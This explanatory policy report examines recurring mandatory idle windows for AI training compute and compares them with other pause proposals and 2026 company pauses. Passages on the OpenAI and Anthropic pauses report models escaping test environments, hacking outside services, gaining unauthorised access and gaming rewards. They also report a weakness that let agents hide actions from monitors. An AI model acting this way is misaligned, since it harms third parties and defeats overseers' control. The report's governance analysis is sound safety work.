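# Mandatory idle periods for AI training compute, and their maintenance and emergency exemptions

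## What an idle window is

An idle window is a period, set in advance by rule, when operators of large AI data centers may not use their machines to train models. Windows would recur on a schedule, such as every quarter, and operators could claim exemptions for maintenance and emergencies. Legislators and researchers have proposed many ways to slow or stop AI development, but no known law, bill or detailed paper sets out a recurring window of this kind. Anyone who wants to judge the idea therefore has to work out its details first, starting with how companies train their models.

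### Training, checkpoints and inference

A frontier model (one among the most capable at a given time) consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the calculation that changes those numbers. The model processes examples, and an algorithm measures the errors in its output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. "Compute" refers to both the machines that do this work and the amount of calculation they perform. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, the first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

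The chips work in step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Meta. Engineers divide the chips into groups, each of which holds a copy of the model and computes corrections to it from its own share of the data. The groups then exchange their corrections, every copy applies the sum, and the next step begins. A normal step takes about 20 seconds. Under the usual method, when one chip fails, all of them restart from the last saved state. With 100,000 GPUs, the Meta team expects a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for useful training. The team's own method restarts only the group with the fault while the others continue, which raises the figure to 80%.

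The saved state, called a checkpoint, holds the weights, the working values of the algorithm that adjusts them, the step number and, as *MoFa* (2025) adds, the seeds of the random number generators, so that the run can resume where it stopped. Developers save often. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, reports that checkpoints were written about every 250 steps and that automatic restarts were treated as routine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends saving every 5 to 10 minutes on a cluster of 512 GPUs.

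Developers save checkpoints mainly to recover from crashes, but *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) notes that checkpoints also let them resume training when compute is not continuously available. *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (2026) tested the extreme case of training only while the electricity grid had surplus renewable power. The study reports that this is feasible, but that the overhead of restarting can dominate when the periods of surplus power are short.

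A stop known in advance is therefore technically easy. The operator can save just before it begins and lose no work, and a 10-minute restart is about 0.2% of a three-day stop. Meta's figure comes from a cluster that stays switched on, and restarting would probably take longer if a rule also made operators cut the power. But most of the time a company loses is the idle window itself.

Post-training follows pre-training and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing part of recent progress to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. Post-training also uses the machines differently from pre-training. In the set-up that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes, one cluster generates attempts,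 another scores them, and a third changes the weights. Only the third needs checkpoints to recover.

Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a customer's question. The generating cluster in reinforcement learning does more or less the same thing, which makes the line between training and inference harder to draw than the definitions suggest. Training also continues after a product's release, because developers keep fine-tuning their models.

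### Five choices

A legislator writing an idle-window rule has to decide whom it covers, what must stop, how long and how often it must stop, whether all sites stop together or in turn, and what to exempt.

A covered site is a data center large enough, by chips or by power, to fall under the rule. Proposals written for other purposes set very different thresholds. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill, counts any site that runs or develops AI models "at scale", and also any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or very high power to each rack of servers. At 700 watts a chip, the rating of the processors behind *K2-Horizon*, 20 megawatts would power fewer than 29,000 chips even if nothing else in the building drew power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,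 2025) would require monitoring of any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That threshold makes sense for a treaty whose members fear hidden clusters, but it seems far too low for a rule about frontier training.

"Site" also needs a careful definition. Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings, so a rule applied to each building separately could miss most of it. The Senate bill deals with this by treating connected sites under common control as one.

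The narrowest rule would forbid only changes to a model's weights, and the widest would require operators to switch off everything in the building. The version considered here forbids training, including reinforcement learning after pretraining, but allows inference for customers. The word "idle" is therefore slightly misleading, because the chips may run inference throughout the window.

Length and frequency together give the idle share, the fraction of a year that windows take up:

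idle share = (windows per year × hours per window) ÷ 8,760

Suppose that every covered site must stop training for 72 consecutive hours each quarter. Nobody has proposed this rule; it is only an example. The four windows would total 288 hours, or 12 days, which is 3.3% of the year. The same total could also be a single 12-day stop each year, five and a half hours a week, or 47 minutes a day, but more frequent stops lose more time to restarts. If each restart took 10 minutes, the daily version would lose another 61 hours a year, raising the real loss to about 4%, while the quarterly version would lose another 40 minutes.

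The example rule leaves open whether sites stop together or in turn. If they stop together, no company gains ground on another and no run can move to another site. If they stop in turn, a company with several sites may be able to keep its run going. Meta's method already allows groups of chips in some buildings to continue while a group elsewhere is down. In the renewable-power study, overlapping periods of surplus at different sites allowed almost continuous training. Every site could then be idle for its full 72 hours while the run slowed only a little, unless the rule also forbade moving the work.

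Exemptions are the last part of the definition. A maintenance exemption would let an operator run otherwise forbidden work during a window because equipment needs service, or count repair time towards the window. An emergency exemption would let an operator break or postpone a window because of an urgent threat that the rule defines. Either exemption can defeat the rule if it is loosely drafted. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta loses 3 to 5% of its GPU time to failures and recovery on a training job with about 32,000 GPUs, which is about the idle share of the example rule. The word "consecutive" is there because many operators would otherwise comply by adding up short periods of downtime, without ever deciding to stop.

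### How a window differs from other kinds of pause

People have used "pause" for several different measures. The best known is the one-off pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. An idle window is far shorter and recurs. Neither measure would halt all AI research or products already on the market, a limit the institute stated for its own proposal in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

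Other pauses begin when something goes wrong. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer stops certain work if its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and stop related work too, and everyone resumes only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. An idle window opens and closes on set dates, whatever the tests have found.

An emergency shutdown order also needs a trigger, but a government issues it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Such an order could stop inference, which an idle window normally leaves running. It might not apply to training at all, because the bill covers systems that companies offer to third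 parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and a model still in training is not yet such a system.

A ban on building data centers, such as the one in the Senate bill, limits future capacity but lets existing sites train around the clock.

A cap on the size of a training run limits the total computation used to train one model. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP. An idle window sets no such limit, so under the example rule a company could train a model of any size if it accepted the interruptions. The word "pause" is used loosely enough that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of a cap a "Compute Pause Button".

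The most similar rule is probably the inference floor, which requires that a minimum share of a company's compute serve outside customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests a floor of 70% and notes that a floor of 100% amounts to a pause, with any compute that customers do not use left idle. An idle window resembles a 100% floor that lasts three days, though a window might still let a company run models for its own staff. A 70% floor is much more restrictive than the example rule, since it leaves at most 30% of a company's compute for everything else on every day of the year, whereas the example rule takes away 3.3% of training time.

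### Three purposes

An idle window could be used to delay AI development, give inspectors access, or practise shutting down. The best design depends on which purpose the legislator has in mind.

Delay depends on the share of the year that chips sit idle, and 12 days is a small share. The true delay would probably be even smaller, because staff can prepare data and plan experiments while the chips are idle. AI Futures Project makes a similar point about its 100% floor, noting that companies could stockpile generated data for later use and people would keep finding efficiencies. New chips also keep arriving. The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a laboratory that pauses while its compute grows will pass later milestones faster than it would have at full speed, making up part of the lost time. Writers on the subject call the unused capacity behind such a jump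 a compute overhang, and a three-day stop would create only a very small one. A legislator who wanted real delay would need much longer windows, at every site at once, with few exemptions.

An idle window meant for inspection has different requirements from one meant for delay. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring chips by establishing whether they are doing inference or training. This is easier at a site where no training should be running than at one where both are under way. The window only needs to be long enough for inspectors to do their work. Staggered dates are a weakness if the aim is delay, but they help inspection because a small team can travel from one site to the next.

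The case for practising shutdowns rests on doubts that anyone could stop a dangerous AI system quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. It also finds that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry the decision out. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid. Regular idle windows would at least make operators find out who gives the order at their sites, how long a stop takes and what breaks. The members of AI Futures Project disagree about how hard to slow development now, but they all favour an early, moderate trial to gain this kind of know-how.

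A drill can be short, and operators learn more from it if they don't know the date in advance. It would also have to cover inference, which the example rule does not, because an escaped system of the kind that worries Colgan and colleagues would be running as inference. Operators who had only ever stopped training would not have practiced the harder task of stopping inference.

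## The proposals and pauses that come closest

Nobody is known to have proposed a recurring idle window, but several proposals would restrict training in other ways. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also repeatedly stopped parts of their own work for days or weeks. The people behind these measures had to decide what stops, what continues, when work resumes and who checks, and a legislator writing an idle-window rule would have to decide the same things.

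### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Anthropic took a similar position at the end of August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the world would benefit if the industry adopted, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace.

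AI Futures Project, the group that suggested the inference floor, published its proposals about a week after the letter. Its members wrote them in less than a week and call them tentative. They define "pacing" as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive. They describe four options and would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally, which the government could enforce with the 100% inference floor. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government can bring in rules that let training resume, and suggests skipping it if catastrophic capabilities still seem far off. An international pause adopted without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its GPUs for a time, because states are harder to check than companies.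 This is the closest the group comes to recommending idle hardware, though as a costly fallback rather than a regular practice.

A more lasting arrangement would combine the 70% inference floor with a second floor of about 25% for safety research, leaving 5% of a company's compute for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects contain some of each, so the group proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety share. Any capability research a company did there would then cost it money and help its competitors. The safety floor would start at perhaps 5% while auditors worked out what companies could redact, then rise. Government measurements of how capable the models were becoming would guide further adjustments.

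The inference floor has a loophole. A company could have an outside firm use its model to generate training data, count that work as customer inference, and then take the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. An idle window that permitted inference would have the same loophole.

Instead of the floors, the government could limit which models companies use for AI research. The group's best guess is that at least nine months should pass after a model finishes training before anyone uses it to help build its successors. The rule would slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, and would delay a model's first chance to sabotage that work or shape its successor's goals. It would have little effect if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so the group hopes sceptics would find it easier to accept.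 Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and judge whether it counted as AI research.

Ideally, the group would cap risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require each company to keep that chance below a limit such as 1% a month. The figure comes from an illustration in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and regulation cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, 40% is roughly 1% a month each. The members concede that this is enormous, since they say the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

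The group's longer list of possible targets for a pacing rule includes idle compute and compute doing "proof-of-work", meaning calculations that only show the chips are busy. The members neither recommend idling compute nor argue against it specifically, but most of their reasons for preferring other measures apply to it. Chips withheld from training can earn money from customers or support safety research, so leaving them idle wastes capacity that an inference floor would keep in use.

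Timing is a more serious problem. The group's modelling suggests that most of the delay from a constant limit on research compute would come while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer the delay to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research. Its members would begin aggressive pacing at about the point where AI can replace all of a company's software engineers, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. A fixed calendar has the same problem as a fixed percentage, because neither depends on what the models can do.

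The members also point out that delay does not fix a misbehaving model. If a model is caught trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the company should withdraw the model and fix the problem, and a risk ceiling would give it a reason to. A window would only delay the next training step by three days.

One advantage of a window is that it relies less on risk assessors' judgement. The group worries that companies would pressure assessors, and that a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute applies to every company alike, and breaches are easier to recognise. A window is about as simple as such a limit can be, because any training at a covered site during those three days breaks the rule, and nobody has to calculate a percentage. Even so, the members name a safety floor of 5 to 20%, rather than a stoppage, as the trial with the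 greatest direct benefit.

### Pauses that end when a condition is met

The older proposals would stop training until someone had shown it was safe to continue. *Coordinated Pausing*, which the research organisation GovAI published in 2023, describes four ways to organise the halt that follows a failed test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with each other in advance to do so. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any one model failed. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause.

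The paper names antitrust law as a particular obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. A legal requirement, such as a mandatory idle window, would probably avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement with one another.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty among all United Nations members that would ban general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve releases and any new training run above a much lower size, perhaps a billion parameters. It could look for secret runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting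 data centers and rewarding whistleblowers. PauseAI accepts that making such systems safe may be impossible, in which case the ban would never end.

By 2026 these thresholds were very strict, because companies had long since released models stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The treaty would now forbid most of what frontier developers do. An idle window restricts them far less, but because it ends on a set date, it gives them no reason to prove that their models are safe. The set date also means that nobody has to agree on what "safe" means before the window can end. Under PauseAI's treaty, or any version of *Coordinated Pausing*, disagreement about that definition could last longer than the pause.

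### Bans on building data centers

Two American measures would slow AI by restricting data centers. One is S. 4214, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects, including government review of AI products before release, protection against job losses, a share of the industry's wealth for the public, limits on electricity bills and environmental harm, a local veto over new sites, and union jobs. Even then, the ban would end only if one of those laws expressly ended it. The Department of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. A rule requiring idle periods would also need these powers.

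Sanders makes his case in the bill's findings, largely by quoting the industry. He cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, and several executives who expect AI to replace much office work. He also notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would favour trying to slow down on similar terms. Sanders tries to meet that condition with export controls that would deny chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws.

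New York's freeze has been in force since 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Applications the department had already judged complete are exempt. The governor's reasons, quoted in Stanciuc's *New York freezes new data centres for a year* (2026), were electricity bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents, not AI safety. The order also exempts centers designed for manufacturing, research, education or health care, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One Year Moratorium* (2026).

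The order has no fixed end date, although politicians and reporters call it a one-year moratorium. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the freeze lasts until another state agency finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year. A delay in the review would extend the freeze. An idle period with a fixed end date avoids this, but only if the rule gives officials no power to extend it.

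Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the non-profit Public Knowledge, criticises the Senate bill in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. The bill would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to slow AI, and she thinks the effect would weaken at each step. Data centers need land, power, cooling and chips, and most of these are available in many countries. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, construction continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This shows that construction can move, but not how much would have gone to those countries anyway.

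Purser also objects to the bill's definition. AI made up only about a quarter of data-center work in 2025, and large cloud and business sites can meet the bill's test for power and equipment without training frontier models. She thinks tying AI safety to union labour and electricity prices makes progress on each harder. Her main question is what Congress would do with the time. She would prefer a stronger public institute to test frontier models, better protection for whistleblowers, and a separate policy on chip exports. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West also stress the need to hold companies accountable.

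One reader of Purser's essay defended the bill as a way to build a coalition, because it introduces people who worry about their jobs or the environment to the wider risks of AI. That may be good politics, and it is a reason to introduce the bill, but it gives no reason to think the moratorium would work.

Part of this criticism does not apply to an idle window. A window restricts training directly, so it needs fewer steps to work than a ban on buildings, and it can leave ordinary cloud computing alone if the definition of a covered site is narrow enough. But Purser's question about how the time would be used is a bigger problem for a window than for a moratorium, because Congress could create a testing institute during a year's pause but not in three days.

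### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The company pauses followed accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra, its next major model, might be capable of serious cyberattacks.

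OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped inference, halting frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers strengthened the research systems and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved, and Fortune reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still waiting.

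Within weeks of the first pause, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, and used them to escape from their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed.

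Anthropic's pauses were more selective, and some began before the summer's incidents. In February it noticed that a model in reinforcement learning was gaming its rewards, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. The company returned to an earlier checkpoint and discarded three days of training, the length of one window under the example rule. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which a model practises) for roughly a month. Staff used the time to rebuild the software and review the environments, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. Anthropic describes this as a freeze on changes, not a halt in training, so the chips may have kept working throughout.

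After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal tests. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a program to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Although no agreement required either company to act, one company's disclosure led the other to look for the same fault and stop related work, which looks a little like the voluntary version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*.

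Between July and the start of October, OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning totaled about 25 days, roughly twice what the example rule would require in a year. This suggests that a developer can survive pauses of that length, but not that developers would accept scheduled ones, because OpenAI chose when to stop and continued whatever work it considered safe or useful.

The companies also differed from an idle-window rule in stopping only the jobs that seemed most dangerous, whether those were training or inference. The September repairs depended on running AI agents, so a rule that switched off everything in the building would have prevented them. Each job resumed when it met the new standards, which took weeks in some cases, while the example rule would have let every job restart after three days. A 72-hour window is probably too short for repairs of this kind unless staff have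 prepared them in advance.

### Who decided, and who could check

In every case the company chose to stop. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. Earlier promises had not proved binding. The same article reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026.

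Outsiders learned most of the details late. OpenAI described its two-week pause on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, and Anthropic described its suspended environments after most of the work had resumed. OpenAI restarted on 1 October and announced this 22 days later, on 23 October. Outsiders had to rely on the companies' own statements to know whether training was under way on any given day.

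METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems in an independent pilot review. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned an independent review of its incidents with METR and agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. Such reviews can show whether a company's safeguards work. Confirming that a cluster of chips did no training between two dates is a different task,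 and neither company reported asking anyone to do it.

### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights before starting. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

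Anthropic used the time to move staff from capability research to safety and security, and reported that it had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research continued, which would make up for only part of the delay, and Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. Because the stop was planned and had a stated earliest end, it was more like an idle window than anything either company had done in the summer. But it was a single delay at one company, and it affected a run that had not yet begun.

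At the same time, Amodei announced that whenever Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to commercial pressure. The AI Futures Project's version would last nine months. Amodei also argued that voluntary steps were not enough and that only a law would make every company comply. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared safety standards and an adjustable limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

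The 14-day wait is the closest thing to a repeated idle period that any developer is known to have adopted. But its timing depends on when Anthropic finishes a model, and the company itself decides which models advance the frontier. The wait also restricts use of the finished model, not the chips, so Anthropic could start training another model the same day.

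## What must stop and what may keep running

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, they decided job by job what to stop. Legislators have to decide in advance, using a definition of "idle" that works at very different sites. The rule could require operators to cut the power, leave the chips on but run no AI work, or stop only training and let inference continue.

### Three definitions of idle

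Cutting the power is the clearest rule, but it disrupts customers the most. They lose every service that runs at the site for three days, unless the operator has spare machines elsewhere. An inspector still couldn't rely on the electricity meter to confirm that the site had shut down. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes how about 3,800 megawatts of demand suddenly left the part of the grid that serves much of Virginia when data centers switched to backup power and kept running. A rule of this kind would have to cover any electricity that reaches the chips, including power from the site's own generators and batteries.

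If the chips stay on but do no AI work, AI customers lose just as much, although ordinary cloud services can continue and the machines restart sooner. The rule is also less clear, because someone has to decide which calculations count as AI. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, warn that a developer could disguise training as a weather forecast, a physics simulation or graphics work. Forbidding all calculation on AI chips would remove the ambiguity but also stop real weather forecasts. This definition seems to have little in its favour except the quicker restart.

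The example rule forbids training and allows inference. Customers who only use finished models lose nothing and may find more capacity available. But the line between what must stop and what may keep running is much harder to draw under this rule, as the following cases show.

### Hard cases

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, because generating the model's attempts is inference and often takes most of the computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generating and scoring attempts occupies 80% of the chips and updating the weights occupies 20%. If the rule forbade only the updates, the company could keep generating attempts during the 72-hour idle period, then use every chip for the delayed updates and catch up in a little over 14 hours. If it could also switch the updating chips to generation during the idle period, it would lose no computing time.

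A developer could probably use only part of a three-day stockpile. The weights are frozen during the window, so all the stored attempts come from the same version of the model. After the first few updates the model behaves differently, and the stored attempts become less useful for training it.

A better rule would forbid changing a model's weights and generating or scoring outputs for that purpose, so the whole reinforcement-learning job would have to stop. But the purpose is hard to determine from outside, because a model solving a programming problem does much the same calculation whether a customer wants the answer or the developer wants to train on it.

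Synthetic data, meaning examples that one model produces to train another, stays useful longer than reinforcement-learning attempts because it need not come from the model being trained. A company could stockpile it for the next big run, as it could under the inference floor. The rule could forbid training on anything the company's models produced during a window, including customers' conversations and data an outside firm generated and graded. Auditors would have to trace where training data came from, possibly months later.

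The legislator could avoid some of this by allowing inference only for outside customers, as in a 100% inference floor. But staff would then be unable to use their own models for three days, even for security work like OpenAI's September repairs.

Fine-tuning a model for a customer is strictly speaking training, though the job is usually much smaller than a frontier run. An exemption for small jobs would spare the customer a wait of up to three days, but it would also give developers a reason to split a large job into small ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Customers who know the dates can plan around four short stops a year, so the exemption doesn't seem worth the loophole.

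Most evaluations can continue because running a finished model through a test is inference, but some require training. For example, AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning a model on AI research tasks to find out whether it has been deliberately underperforming in tests. Safety research often involves training too. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its own proposed limit on using models in AI research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. The case for dropping exemptions is stronger for a three-day window, because most safety experiments can wait that long.

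Developers use small experiments to choose the methods for their largest runs. If an idle period allowed every run below some size, a company could fill a whole site with small runs to prepare its next model. Any allowance for small runs should therefore limit their total size across the company.

When a training run spans several sites, the rule could require it to stop at all of them as soon as any participating covered site enters its idle period.

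When a cloud company owns the data center, a customer may be the one doing the training. Seferis and Fist report that cloud providers already record which machines a customer reserves, for how long, how much data moves between them and how much energy they use. Providers do not collect the customer's code or data. A provider could therefore stop a customer's cluster for three days but might struggle to tell whether a cluster left running was being used for training.

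The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for power grids, has drafted rules that would register the owner and the operator of a large computing site separately. An idle-window rule would also need to name the tenant. The owner would have to announce the dates, write them into contracts and keep records. The ban on training should apply to the tenant wherever it rents machines, since the tenant could otherwise move its training to a site that is not in a window.

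### Deciding who is covered

Counting chips comes closest to measuring what a site can train, but it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that several sites of around 5,000 chips might jointly do a large training run. They expect such runs to stay in a few big data centers without restrictions, but to spread out once a treaty bans them, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small sites.

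Scher and Thiergart worry about well-funded governments breaking a treaty. A company that could gain at most 12 days of training a year has much less reason to rebuild its run around scattered sites. The decentralised training experiments that Seferis and Fist cite cut communication between sites about 500-fold, but used only 32 chips and models of up to a billion parameters. A threshold of tens of thousands of chips would probably work for the example rule if it counted connected sites together. It would need regular revision because each new generation of chips is more powerful.

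Power is easier to observe than chips, and a regulator enforcing idle periods could start from the lists of large power users that grid regulators are already making. On 9 October 2026, federal regulators approved a registry of sites that need 50 megawatts or more on the grid run by PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. The registry will record each site's location, power supply and schedule for increasing its load, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. NERC's proposed standards use the same 50-megawatt threshold for sites that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.

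At 700 watts a chip, 50 megawatts would power at most about 71,000 chips, and fewer once cooling and other equipment are included. A site with tens of thousands of chips could therefore fall below the 50-megawatt threshold. The measure also includes cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud sites that do no AI training. It excludes any site that runs entirely on its own power plant, because NERC's draft definition covers only sites connected to the main grid.

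A rule could instead limit the computation used in each training run, which looks more precise. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Caputo argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that these thresholds rest on the assumption that progress comes mainly from larger pre-training runs. "Reasoning" models also improve through later training and extra computation during use, so two models with the same pre-training total can differ greatly in ability. Caputo thinks the Act's wording would have to be read quite broadly to count everything that made the better model better.

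Caputo wrote when some researchers thought pre-training was reaching its limits. Large pre-training runs have continued since then, as Anthropic's plans for January show, so a threshold based on them still covers some training. But his criticism gets stronger as post-training accounts for more of the progress, even if pre-training continues.

A per-run threshold also fits a three-day window badly. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so a site with 100,000 of them running at 40% of that rate would complete about 10^25 operations in 72 hours. If a rule stopped only runs above the European threshold, the site could start and finish a run of nearly that size inside the window.

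Developers could also split runs to stay below the threshold. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank payments to avoid money-laundering reports. A developer might pass a half-trained model from one cloud account to another, or run parts of the job under several accounts at once and combine the results.

They argue that regulators could probably detect a split run if providers kept the records described above, checked customers' identities and reported large jobs to a central body. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run. A developer normally wants a model within about 18 months, so they would count the system a success if it made evasion take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. However, the central reporting exists only in part, and the scheme depends on a provider watching its customers,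 which a company training in its own data center doesn't have. Splitting is less of a concern for the example rule, because it bans all training at covered sites, whatever the size of the run.

Finally, the rule could cover every company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI computing, at all its sites and whatever training method it uses. It would miss a developer that achieved similar results for less money, and companies could hide spending by renting from an affiliate or paying for chips with shares. It would also include companies that spend heavily on inference alone, but they would have no training to stop. It is probably best to choose companies by their spending or their record of training frontier models, then use chips or power to decide which of their sites need inspection.

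### Stopping and restarting

Everyone would know the date of an idle period months ahead, but the grid operator needs more detail. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline, recommends that large sites supply forecasts of their demand from seven days to five minutes ahead, warn of planned jumps or drops, and keep someone available at all hours. It also recommends that grid operators coordinate planned outages at these sites, as they already do for power plants.

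Shortly before the window, the developer finishes the current training step, saves a checkpoint and confirms that it is readable. In reinforcement learning, the developer also has to decide whether to wait for unfinished attempts or discard them. It can then end the job.

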